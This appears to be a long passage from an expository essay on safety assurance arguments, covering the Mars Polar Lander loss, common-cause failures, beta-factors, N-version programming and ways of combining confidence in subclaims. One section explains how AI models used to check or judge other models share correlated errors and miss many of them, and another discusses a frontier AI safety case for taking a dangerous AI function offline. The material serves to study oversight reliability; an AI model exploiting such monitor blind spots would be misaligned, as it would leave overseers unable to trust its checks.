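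A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produces two readings. In two later tests on a lander built for a 2001 mission, the longest signals lasted 26.5 and 25 milliseconds, so the flaw would have caused an early shutdown both times.

An argument by component for this part of the landing might have had the parent claim "the engines stop at touchdown and not before", with these subclaims:

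1. The legs unfold and support the lander.
2. Each sensor gives a signal when its leg touches the ground.
3. The software orders a shutdown promptly after two positive readings in a row from a sensor that is not stuck.
4. The engines stop when the software orders it.

All four subclaims could have been true on the day of the crash. The missing subclaim is that no signal from before the lander reached 40 metres can cause a shutdown. In contract terms, the software assumed that two positive readings meant either the ground or a stuck sensor. The sensors did not guarantee this while the legs were unfolding, so nothing discharged the assumption.

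Whether every part behaved as specified depends on which specification one uses. The system requirements stated that use of the sensor data "shall not begin" until the lander was 12 metres (later changed to 40) above the surface. The engineers left this sentence out of the software specification. The program met that specification but not the intention behind the system requirements. Even the original sentence did not mention false signals, and a programmer might have thought that recording a reading early did not count as using it.

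Each of the other requirements was sensible on its own. The engineers had the software start reading the sensors long before landing to avoid a sudden increase in the processor's workload, which had caused trouble on other missions. The test at 40 metres was meant to exclude stuck sensors. Together, the requirements let the software store a false touchdown signal and then accept the sensor that had produced it as working.

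People on the project also had the information they needed. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals. Two weeks later, the software team reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about the signals. Finding the error from the code alone was hard. *Error Checking*, a column in Dr. Dobb's, rewrites the logic as three short routines and reports that confirming the error took a long session with pencil and paper, even with JPL's explanation at hand.

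### The dispute over arguing part by part

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, considers accidents like this one a growing problem. "Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed," she told Control, a magazine for automation engineers. In her view, safety is an emergent property, which arises when components interact within a larger context, so engineers cannot establish it by checking each component separately.

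Leveson begins instead with constraints on the whole system. *System safety engineering* (2014), a summary of one of her books, gives the example of the chemical plant at Bhopal in India, where methyl isocyanate must never touch water. Engineers then ask what could violate the constraint, and their answers may involve operators, managers and regulators as well as valves. They do not need to predict every accident in detail. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026), from the same school of thought, argues that engineers who analyze a system's hazards thoroughly can prevent whole classes of accidents, for example by adding interlocks or making parts less dependent on each other.

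Researchers on modular certification want to reuse arguments about components. Airliners traditionally had a separate computer for each function, such as the autopilot. Newer designs run several functions on shared computers, but much of the saving from sharing is lost if engineers have to assess every combination of functions from scratch. In 2001, regulators certified only whole aeroplanes and had no provision for certifying software components separately.

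Rushby concedes much to Leveson's side, using Concorde's tyres as an example. The tyres normally affect the rest of the aircraft by carrying weight on the runway and giving off heat after retraction. But a disintegrating tyre can also pierce a fuel tank in the wing, and no ordinary description of how the tyre and aircraft interact includes this. Engineers can discover the danger only by examining the tyres on that particular aircraft. Rushby concludes that modular certification is infeasible in its most general form, and defends it only for software functions that share a partitioned computer system, with contracts that cover failures.

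Rushby and Leveson agree that safety depends on interactions and that somebody has to look for hazards in the whole system. They differ over how far engineers can later rely on evidence about a component without repeating that search. If the car manufacturer buys a cheaper decision unit that satisfies the same contracts, engineers following Rushby's approach check the new unit against the contracts and leave the rest of the argument unchanged. Under Leveson's approach, they would analyse the whole system again, including the driver. For example, the new unit might brake later and more smoothly, and drivers who no longer notice it working might come to rely on it too much.

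Arguing part by part depends on whether the contracts include every influence that matters. This is plausible for programs on a partitioned processor, which can affect each other through only a few channels, such as memory, processor time and messages, but much less plausible for a tyre or a driver. The case for arguing this way therefore seems strong for the decision unit's software and weak for the car as a whole.

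Mars Polar Lander provides some support for both approaches. The project had no formal fault tree for the whole system before launch, and JPL criticized this. After NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, more than 50 experts drew one up for the landing and identified a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure. They dropped the matter because the contractor's description of the software and its testing satisfied them. Analyzing the whole system led them to the right question, but they needed better evidence about the sensors and the software to answer it. Comparing the software's assumptions with a sensor contract that listed false signals could have supplied that evidence.

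### What an interaction subclaim must contain

An argument that splits a claim by component therefore needs at least one subclaim about interactions, which should be based on a list of the ways the parts can affect each other. Rushby's *Compositional Assurance* warns of interfaces that engineers overlook, such as those through the physical equipment the computers control, and of unintended interfaces that arise from shared resources or faults.

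The braking system has an interaction of the kind that engineers might overlook. When a car brakes hard, its nose dips and the camera tilts towards the road. The detector might then lose the pedestrian, and the decision unit might release the brakes. No cable carries this influence from the brakes to the camera, so it would not appear on a wiring diagram. A subclaim about it could read:

> At decelerations of up to 8 metres per second squared, the nose dips by at most 2 degrees. The detector meets its accuracy requirements at every dip up to 2 degrees. If the detector still loses the pedestrian for up to 0.3 seconds, the decision unit keeps braking.

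A claim about an interaction between parts states what one part does to another, how large the effect can be and under what conditions, whether the affected part can tolerate it, and what happens if it briefly cannot. For Mars Polar Lander, the claim would be that the sensors may give false signals while the legs unfold, that these signals end well before the lander reaches 40 metres, and that the software discards every reading from before that point. The argument also requires a side-claim that the parts have no other important influence on each other. Partitioning can support this side-claim for software, but for everything else the support has to come from an analysis of the whole system.

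Integration tests, which run the parts together, can reveal influences that nobody listed. Engineers eventually found the lander's flaw this way while testing the 2001 lander. One of them pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early, released it, and was surprised when the engines later shut down at the wrong time.

A passed test is weaker evidence, because an interaction may depend on timing. If the software reads a sensor every 10 milliseconds, a false signal lasting 12 milliseconds produces two readings only when the first reading falls within the signal's first 2 milliseconds, which has a one in five chance. If all three legs give independently timed signals of that length, the chance that none of them triggers the flaw is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, so about half of such tests would miss the fatal error. Engineers can improve the test by feeding the software longer signals and varying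 their timing, but they have to suspect false signals first. The lander's team did test the software with a sensor that was stuck on. The software handled this correctly, which gave the team some confidence in it, although a brief signal could still trigger the flaw.

A test is also evidence only about the configuration tested. On 4 June 1998, engineers unfolded the lander's legs with the touchdown software running and saw no false touchdown. They then pushed up on the footpads by hand, and the software did not detect that either, because the sensors had been wired incorrectly due to an error in a drawing. They corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads again, and this time the software detected a touchdown. They did not repeat the leg unfolding, although JPL concluded that doing so might have revealed the flaw.

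## Shared causes and dependent subclaims

The wiring error that engineers found on Mars Polar Lander had disabled the touchdown sensors on all three legs at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, define it as a failure in which two or more components are faulty at the same time, or nearly so, as a direct result of a shared cause. The components need not affect each other; for example, fog can blind two unconnected cameras.

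Subclaims can also be false together even when the components they describe have nothing in common. Suppose engineers test the pedestrian detector and the decision unit on the same simulator, in which pedestrians walk but never run. On a real street, a child runs into the road. The detector briefly loses the blurred figure, and the decision unit, which predicts positions from walking speed, orders braking too late. Both components had good test reports, but both subclaims were false because the simulator assumed that pedestrians never run. A faulty specification used by two teams can also make both of their subclaims false.

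A split can be valid even if its subclaims share causes or depend on one another. Suppose the manufacturer adds a second channel to the braking system, with a radar and its own detector, so that either channel can make the car brake. The claim that the car brakes for a pedestrian in its path then follows from either "the camera channel works" or "the radar channel works". But this step doesn't establish how often both channels fail at once. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, the step doesn't justify multiplying the two rates to conclude that the car fails to brake once in a million.

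The effect of dependence between subclaims varies with how the argument uses them. Suppose a parent claim needs two subclaims to be true, and a reader is 99 per cent sure of each. If the doubts are unrelated, the probability that both are true is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent. If all the doubt comes from one simulator, the subclaims are true or false together and the probability is 99 per cent, so the dependence does no harm. It does harm when the author relies on one subclaim to hold if the other fails, as with the two channels, or on each of two tests to catch faults the other misses. If each test misses a certain fault with a probability of 1 in 100, a reader may expect both to miss it once in 10,000. If both run on the same simulator, they could both miss it once in 100.

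### The beta-factor

The usual way to allow for shared causes in a calculation is the beta-factor model, which dates from 1974 and the nuclear power industry, according to Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*. The number β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause, and in the simplest version such a cause disables every channel. If each of two channels fails with probability p on a demand, then

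> chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

Here βp covers the shared causes, and ((1 − β)p)² covers separate failures that coincide. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the sum is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 5 failures in 100,000 demands. That is about fifty times the one in a million expected if the channels were fully independent, even though 95 per cent of each channel's failures are still independent.

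Almost all of the remaining risk comes from shared causes, so improving the channels or adding another helps less than one might expect. Making each channel ten times more reliable, with the same β, makes the pair ten times more reliable, not a hundred. Adding a third channel removes the 0.0000009 risk from independent failures but leaves the 0.00005 risk from shared causes.

The result therefore depends heavily on β, and engineers seldom see enough failures in their own system to measure it. Many use the checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. They answer 37 questions about eight kinds of defence, add up the scores and look up the corresponding β. Govardhan Rao objects that the questions reflect the technology of their time, and that the estimates are often too high, which can lead companies to add unnecessary safety features. Govardhan Rao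 also found in railway incident records that most common-cause failures came from how people operated the equipment, whereas the standard concentrates on design.

Field data from the oil industry suggest the opposite problem, that assumed values of β may be too low. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and classified the failures as independent or dependent. They recommend values of β from 11 per cent for pressure safety valves to 20 per cent for fire dampers, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in the industry's handbook for all the equipment they studied. For emergency shutdown valves the new figure is 12 per cent, which in the two-channel example would mean about 12 failures in 100,000.

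The two findings are compatible because they concern different estimates in different industries. Hauge and colleagues also found that some installations had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups while others had a great many. A β from a handbook or checklist is therefore an average that may not fit a particular system, so an argument that uses one should include a claim that it fits.

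### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so running several copies gives little protection against them. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. Proponents hoped that the teams would make different mistakes, so their programs would fail independently.

In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, and they reported the experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification that originated at an aerospace company. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students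 were not allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program, which others had already tested on several million cases.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and in two of those tests eight programs failed together.

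The programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of these programs failed 231 times as a result, and another failed 37 times, always on tests that the first also failed. But programs with the same mistake do not always fail on the same tests. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. Because of this mistake, each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times, but two or more failed on the same test only eight times.

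Voting still helped, since the average group of three programs failed in 4 tests out of 100,000, about seventeen times less often than the average single program. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed in only about one test in a million. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) adds that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average does not guarantee the reliability of any particular system.

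Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students sharply criticized the experiment. They objected that the programs were small, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the result measured only "their casual programming process and their classroom programmers". In a later UCLA experiment with a stricter method, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

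Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 tests were only an entry check, after the students had done their own testing. The UCLA programs were also small, and their 64-page specification dictated the algorithms, which left little room for the teams to differ. Most importantly, counting identical faults does not test independence. Knight and Leveson's programs often failed together because of apparently unrelated faults in different parts of the code. Nobody had tested the UCLA programs for independent failure. A NASA-led group that included Kelly, one of the critics, tested 20 other programs for it and also rejected independence.

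The reply seems convincing about independence, but it leaves open how large the effect is for professional teams and large programs. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied. The little evidence from industry suggests a modest benefit. Littlewood and colleagues cite a 1985 experiment with professional programmers in which a backup version masked about 70 per cent of the main version's failures.

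### Hard inputs

The programs could fail together even though the students had worked apart. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why. They imagine all the programs that teams might write for a given specification, and let θ(x) be the fraction of them that would fail on an input x. A difficult input has a high θ. If two teams work independently, their programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, this gives

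> chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Multiplying the two failure rates gives the square of the average but leaves out the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. Because the variance is never negative, the result is too low unless every input is equally difficult, in which case it is correct.

For example, suppose that 1 per cent of the pedestrians in the car's path wear dark clothes at night, and that one in ten of the detectors that teams might build would miss them. No detector misses anyone else. A detector chosen at random then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of demands, as in the earlier example. Two detectors both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of demands, which is a hundred times the one in a million expected if their failures were independent. Once the first detector has failed, the pedestrian must be one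 of those in dark clothes, so the second has a one in ten chance of failing too. The failures are correlated even if the teams shared no code, staff or supplier, because the same pedestrians are hard for both detectors.

In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) consider teams that deliberately use different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulties:

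> chance that both fail = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It can also be negative, in which case the pair fails together less often than independent programs would. Suppose method A produces camera detectors, which fail only on the 1 per cent of pedestrians in dark clothes, with probability 0.1. Method B produces radar detectors, which fail with the same probability on the 1 per cent standing next to parked cars. If no pedestrian belongs to both groups, the two never fail together. If one in a thousand does, both fail on 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001 of demands, which is a tenth of the rate for two camera detectors and ten times the rate for independent failures.

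An engineer cannot simply put real numbers into these formulas, because estimating θ for one input would require many independently written programs. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project today. They also warn that if B's detectors are much less reliable than A's, B's may fail so often on A's hard cases that two A detectors would be better.

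### When one AI model checks another

Companies increasingly have one language model check the work of another. An assurance argument might then include one subclaim that model A's code has no serious flaws and another that model B reviewed the code and found none. As with the braking channels, multiplying the two error rates would be a mistake unless the models err independently.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, pairs matched 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among those options at random. On the larger one, pairs matched 42 per cent of the time on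 average, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

Choosing a model from another company helps only a little. In a statistical model of the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture by about 8, but pairs that shared neither still agreed about 40 per cent of the time. In an extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

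More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across companies and architectures. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 2025 with a different measure. Part of this trend may come from mistakes in the answer keys. When the official answer is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as making the same error, and such cases make up a larger share of a more accurate model's errors. But if the trend is real, the problem will get worse as models improve, because people will choose the most accurate models as checkers.

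Agreement on wrong answers is only half of what an assessor needs to know, because it leaves out how often the checker is wrong on the questions that the first model got wrong. Suppose both models are 90 per cent accurate on questions with three wrong options. If their errors were unrelated, the checker would be wrong on a tenth of A's errors and would choose the same wrong answer in a third of those cases, so it would approve about 3 per cent of A's errors. Now suppose that hard questions are hard for both, so that the checker is wrong on half of A's errors, and that the wrong answers match 60 per cent of the time. It then approves 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent of them. (The 60 per cent is Kim and colleagues' average, and the half is an assumption.)

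Kim and colleagues observed this effect when they used some of the models as judges and counted an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves, and often overrated those from their own company the most. A judge that reads another model's reasoning, instead of only comparing answers, might do better, or the reasoning might lead it to accept a wrong answer.

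Model B's review is therefore evidence about A's code, and its strength depends on what share of A's errors B misses. Engineers can measure this share by testing B on known errors by A. If B overlooks 60 of 200, it misses 30 per cent of such errors, however accurate it is in general. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge against known correct answers.

The same question arises when language models write the software. N-version programming used to be expensive because every version needed its own team. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes renewed experiments with it now that models can produce many versions cheaply. This does not make the versions independent, though, and versions from one model have more in common than those written by 27 students at two universities.

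### Looking for shared causes

An argument that relies on redundancy needs a claim about shared causes. Bloomfield and Rushby include independence among the conditions that a side-claim can record, and they multiply the confidence in several subclaims only when those subclaims are independent. For most systems, "the channels are independent" is too strong to be true. A claim that engineers could support would be more limited:

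> The camera and radar channels share no power supply, processor or software. The only known conditions that impair both are heavy rain and pedestrians partly hidden by parked cars. Both channels fail together on at most 1 in 20,000 demands, including demands under these conditions.

Civil aviation has an established way of finding the shared causes that such a claim should cover. Engineers who follow the industry guideline ARP4761 inspect each zone of the aircraft for equipment that one leak or fire could disable together. They study events outside the system, such as a bird strike or a burst tyre like Concorde's. They also examine the failures that a fault tree combines with "and", to see whether one error in design, manufacture or maintenance could cause them all.

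Nuclear engineers rely more on records of past failures. The project that Chatri and colleagues describe pools data from nine countries with 202 reactors. It has recorded 2,197 common-cause events, and in 173 of them every redundant component failed. The dominant causes of these complete failures were human actions in design or operation rather than faulty manufacture. So two pumps from different factories may still fail together if the same technician maintains both using the same wrong procedure.

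In the United States, analysts use such records to estimate the probability that a failure involves exactly two, three or more components in a group, which gives more detail than a single β. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also separates these probabilities by cause. For one type of pump failure, about 1.1 per cent of failures in a group of two affect both pumps, but 3.5 per cent do when the cause is environmental, such as debris or heat.

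Common-cause failure rates have become harder to estimate as plants have reduced the number of failures. American plants recorded about 33 common-cause events a year around 2000 and about 3 a year from 2017 to 2020. For digital control systems, the international database has only ten events, which is too few to establish a rate. All the redundant components failed in five of them.

A general figure such as β should cover only the shared causes that nobody has identified. If one digital controller operates several pumps, Ma and colleagues want analysts to show that dependence explicitly in the plant's risk model. Similarly, if both channels of the braking system send their orders through one decision unit, that unit needs its own subclaim, because including it in β would hide it.

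To find shared evidence, an assessor searches the argument rather than the machine. For each subclaim, the assessor can list the test reports, data, tools, specifications and assumptions that support it, down to the bottom of its branch. The assessor then takes each entry that appears under several subclaims, supposes it is wrong, and checks which subclaims lose their support. Without the simulator, the braking argument might still have track tests for the camera detector but no evidence for the radar detector and the decision unit. The remedy is to test those two in another way, or to make the simulator's accuracy a separate claim, supported by evidence from real streets. Two reports may also share a source without citing it, for example if the same engineer chose the test cases for both.

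### Evidence that diversity worked

Manufacturers can also reduce shared causes by deliberately making the channels different. Littlewood and colleagues distinguish diversity in how people build the versions, in the versions themselves, and in how the versions fail. Only diversity in how they fail directly protects people. The other two kinds may lead to it, but two programs written in different languages by teams that never met may still both fail to respond correctly to the same pedestrian at night.

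Diversity also has drawbacks. Airbus put diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 airliners, although their certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and systems engineers, and that communication helps to catch errors in the requirements. Each company used more than one type of processor. Boeing's reason is a good one if the requirements are the most likely source of errors, since a mistake there would end up in every version.

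The most direct evidence of diversity is a test of the whole pair under realistic conditions. Stricter targets require more testing, as with failure-free driving. Littlewood and colleagues' figures, scaled up, imply that a claim that the pair fails on at most 1 in 20,000 demands, with 99 per cent confidence, needs about 92,000 demands on which at least one channel works. A claim of at most one in a million needs 4.6 million. For software on which lives depend, the amount of testing becomes infeasible. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability such software requires, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

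A manufacturer with less ambitious targets can learn more from each test by concentrating on failures. If engineers collect 100 real cases in which the camera channel missed a pedestrian and replay the radar recordings from those moments, they can count how often the radar missed the person too. If the radar fails once in 1,000 demands, independently of the camera, they would expect to find no such cases. Ten would mean that the pair fails about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times more often than multiplying the two failure rates would predict. The recordings might also show what the ten pedestrians had in common.

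## How much confidence passes from the subclaims to the parent

An assessor who has studied the evidence might be 95 per cent sure that the camera and radar channels fail together on at most 1 in 20,000 demands. A reader needs both figures, because the failure rate describes the braking system and the 95 per cent describes the assessor's confidence in the claim. That confidence would fall if the assessor learned that the test drivers had avoided rain.

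Bloomfield and Rushby, in their December 2025 report, define confidence in a claim as somebody's subjective probability that it is true. Doubt is the remainder, so 95 per cent confidence leaves 5 per cent doubt. Confidence and failure rates come together in one formula:

> overall risk = confidence × (risk if the argument is right) + doubt × (risk if it is wrong).

Suppose the assessor thinks that if the claim is wrong, both channels may fail together once in 1,000 demands. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.00005 + 0.05 × 0.001, or about 1 in 10,000. About half of it comes from the possibility that the claim is wrong. Even if the channels never failed together when the claim was right, the overall risk would be 1 in 20,000.

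Bloomfield and Rushby give an example for each side of the debate over expressing confidence in numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on risk estimates that were too low, although engineers were seriously worried about the seals in cold weather. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to calculate confidence only after reviewers have accepted the argument as sound and dealt with its defeaters. The numbers can then help a company compare two arguments, or decide where cheaper evidence is enough for a less critical system.

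### Seven formulas for one step

When a step has a single subclaim, the assessor calculates confidence in the parent by multiplication. For example, 80 per cent confidence in the subclaim, 90 per cent in the side-claim and a factor of 0.95 for the inference itself give 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684.

A decomposition step has several subclaims, and the right way to combine them depends on how they are related. Bloomfield and Rushby compare seven formulas on three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, leaving the side-claim aside:

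| Formula | Relation it assumes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All must be true; any dependence between them | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| Product | All must be true; independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | All must be true; each builds on the earlier ones | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Equal average | Each covers a separate and equal share of the concerns | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.85 |
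| Weighted average | Each covers a separate share, and the shares differ | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Containment | The strongest covers everything that the others cover | Largest of the three | 0.9 |
| Diversity | Each addresses the whole parent claim; independent | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

The conditional chain also uses 0.89, the confidence in the second subclaim if the first is true, and 0.95, the confidence in the third if the first two are true. For the weighted average, Bloomfield and Rushby print 0.865, but the expression beside it comes to 0.86. They seem to have swapped two of the weights.

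Depending on the formula, the same three starting figures give a doubt about the parent of anywhere from 0.003 to 0.45, a factor of 150. Choosing the wrong formula can therefore cause a much larger error than misjudging a subclaim by a few points.

### When every subclaim must be true

In a sound step, the subclaims entail the parent, so the parent can be false only when at least one subclaim is false. The chance of that is no more than the sum of the doubts about each subclaim, so doubt about the parent is at most 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2. This limit holds however the subclaims depend on each other. The worst case is when no two subclaims are ever false together, because their separate chances of being false then add up with no overlap.

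If the subclaims are independent, the probability that all three are true is the product of their probabilities. If they are not, the assessor can still multiply, but has to use a conditional chain, estimating each subclaim's probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies the sum of doubts and the product to the argument that a dangerous AI function goes out of service within a week. Barrett and colleagues chose the input values for illustration. They put the evidence for one-day detection at 60 per cent and its side-claim at 80 per cent, which makes 48 per cent for the detection subclaim. The subclaims about updating the safety case and taking the system offline come to 81 and 56 per cent in the same way. The product is

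> 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 0.22.

The doubts are 52, 19 and 44 per cent, which add up to more than 100, so the sum of doubts does not guarantee any confidence in the parent claim. Including a side-claim for the whole step, with 80 per cent confidence, lowers the product of the confidences to 17 per cent.

Barrett and colleagues also calculated how much confidence each component of this fragment would need for the whole to reach 95 per cent. The fragment has seven components: three pieces of evidence, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim for the step. Each would need about 99.3 per cent by either formula, which Barrett and colleagues expect to be extremely difficult to achieve. A full safety case has many more components.

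Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the product is exactly right for this argument because the subclaims already form a chain. The second subclaim is that there will be an update within five days of detecting an attack, so it is conditional on detection. This seems correct if the assessors had that condition in mind when they chose their figures. But 22 per cent is then the probability that all three time limits hold, and the parent claim can be true without them. If detection took two days and the update three, the system could still go offline within the week. The result measures how much the argument supports the parent claim, and does not mean that the function has a 78 per cent chance of staying in service too long.

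Both formulas give very low figures for large arguments, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend them for general use. Part of the problem may be the inputs. An assessor who is 99 per cent sure of a claim and splits it into ten independent pieces should be about 99.9 per cent sure of each. If the assessor gives each piece 99 per cent out of habit, the product is about 90 per cent, and the more detailed argument looks worse although nobody has found a new reason for doubt.

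Comparisons suffer less from this problem. Barrett and colleagues consider two defeaters: that new kinds of attack can go unnoticed for weeks, and that managers under pressure might keep the system online. Refuting the first would raise the evidence for detection from 60 to 85 per cent and the overall figure from 17 to 25. Refuting the second would raise the evidence for removal from 80 to 90 per cent and the overall figure from 17 to 20. Because the formula multiplies the components, the first refutation helps more whatever values the other components have.

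### When each subclaim supports the whole parent

Suppose testing gives an assessor 95 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90 per cent. If the two methods go wrong independently, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and confidence is 99.5 per cent. If static analysis finds nothing that testing misses, confidence stays at 95 per cent. The second case is containment, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider useful mainly for giving a cautious figure when nobody can justify assuming independence.

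The choice matters more when the methods are weak. Two methods at 49 per cent each give a combined confidence of 74 per cent if they are independent, but if we don't know whether they are, the true figure could be anywhere from 49 to 98 per cent.

This calculation differs from the logic of the step, in which Bloomfield and Rushby join the subclaims with "and". They acknowledge the difference and explain it in terms of concerns, which are specific scenarios in which the parent claim is false. Confidence is the share of concerns, by weight, that at least one of the methods has removed.

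The step also has a side-claim, that the methods are diverse and independent enough. With 90 per cent confidence in it, the result becomes

> 0.995 × 0.9 = 0.8955,

or about 89.5 per cent. Further testing could never lift this above 90 per cent, because the side-claim sets the ceiling.

Oddly, the result is lower than the 95 per cent from testing alone, because the multiplication assigns the parent zero confidence if the side-claim is false. But even if the two methods share a weakness, the tests still support 95 per cent confidence. Including that case gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99 per cent. The multiplication is easier to defend for a list of hazards, since a missing hazard may well make the system unsafe. In general, it gives a cautious minimum for confidence in the parent.

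Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) similarly argue, in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, that if the side-claim justifying a step fails, the parent claim becomes uncertain, not false. They note that one could express this by giving the parent a probability of 50 per cent whenever the side-claim is false, which would give 94.55 per cent in the example. They warn against this because the number would suggest more precision than the assessors' knowledge supports.

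### When each subclaim covers its own share

For a split by hazard, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the weighted average. In their example, 60 per cent of the risk comes from hazard 1 alone, 30 per cent from hazard 2 alone, and 10 per cent from everything else. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90, 95 and 80 per cent, so

> 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.905.

Suppose the parent claim is that the system controls every hazard. It is false if any subclaim is false, so it cannot be more probable than the weakest subclaim, which has a probability of 80 per cent. The doubts about the three subclaims add up to 35 per cent, so the parent's probability is at least 65 per cent. A figure of 90.5 per cent is therefore impossible if the three inputs are the probabilities that the subclaims are true.

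The result makes sense on Bloomfield and Rushby's reading of the inputs, in which the 90 per cent for hazard 1 is the share of the concerns about that hazard that the evidence has removed. One tenth of those concerns remain, and since hazard 1 accounts for 60 per cent of all concerns, they amount to 6 per cent of the total. The other two subclaims leave 1.5 and 2 per cent, so the doubt about the parent is 9.5 per cent. The probabilities that the three subclaims are true are then 94, 98.5 and 98 per cent, and the parent's 90.5 is below all of them, as it should be. The calculation treats the system as having no chance of being safe before anyone produces evidence.

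An assessor therefore has to decide what "90 per cent confident about hazard 1" means before choosing a formula. If it means a 90 per cent chance that the system controls the hazard, and the parent claim covers every hazard, the formulas for subclaims that must all be true apply. If it means that nine tenths of the original worry is gone, the weighted average applies. The second reading suits decisions about where to work next, since it shows how much each improvement would add to the total. Raising hazard 1 from 90 to 95 per cent adds 3 points, while raising "everything else" from 80 to 95 adds only 1.5.

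The weighted average also works when the parent claim is about a single event. Suppose the claim is that the system will handle the next hazardous situation safely, and each weight is the chance that this situation will be of the corresponding kind. Only one kind will occur, so only its subclaim matters, and the parent claim has a 90.5 per cent probability of being true.

### When subclaims depend on each other in several ways

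None of the seven formulas fits subclaims with a more complicated relationship, such as two that both depend on a third. Assessors can use a Bayesian network for these, which is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain statement and each arrow means that one statement affects the probability of another. The assessors supply the probabilities for each node, and software works out the consequences.

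In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers want to show by testing that a program is correct. The developers wrote the program from a specification, and the testers used the same specification to build the test oracle, which judges the results. The probabilities, which Bloomfield and Rushby admit they "plucked from the air", include these:

- The specification is correct with a probability of 99 per cent.
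- If it is correct, the program is correct with a probability of 99 per cent and the oracle with 95 per cent. If it is wrong, these fall to 50 and 2 per cent.
- A faulty program passes its tests 5 per cent of the time if the oracle is correct, and 30 per cent of the time if the oracle is faulty.

The oracle has about a 94 per cent chance of being correct overall. If that figure also held for faulty programs, they would pass their tests about 6.5 per cent of the time. But learning that a program is faulty raises the chance that its specification is wrong from 1 to 34 per cent, and lowers the chance that the oracle is correct to 64 per cent. A faulty program therefore passes about 0.64 × 5 + 0.36 × 30 = 14 per cent of the time, more than twice the 6.5 per cent figure.

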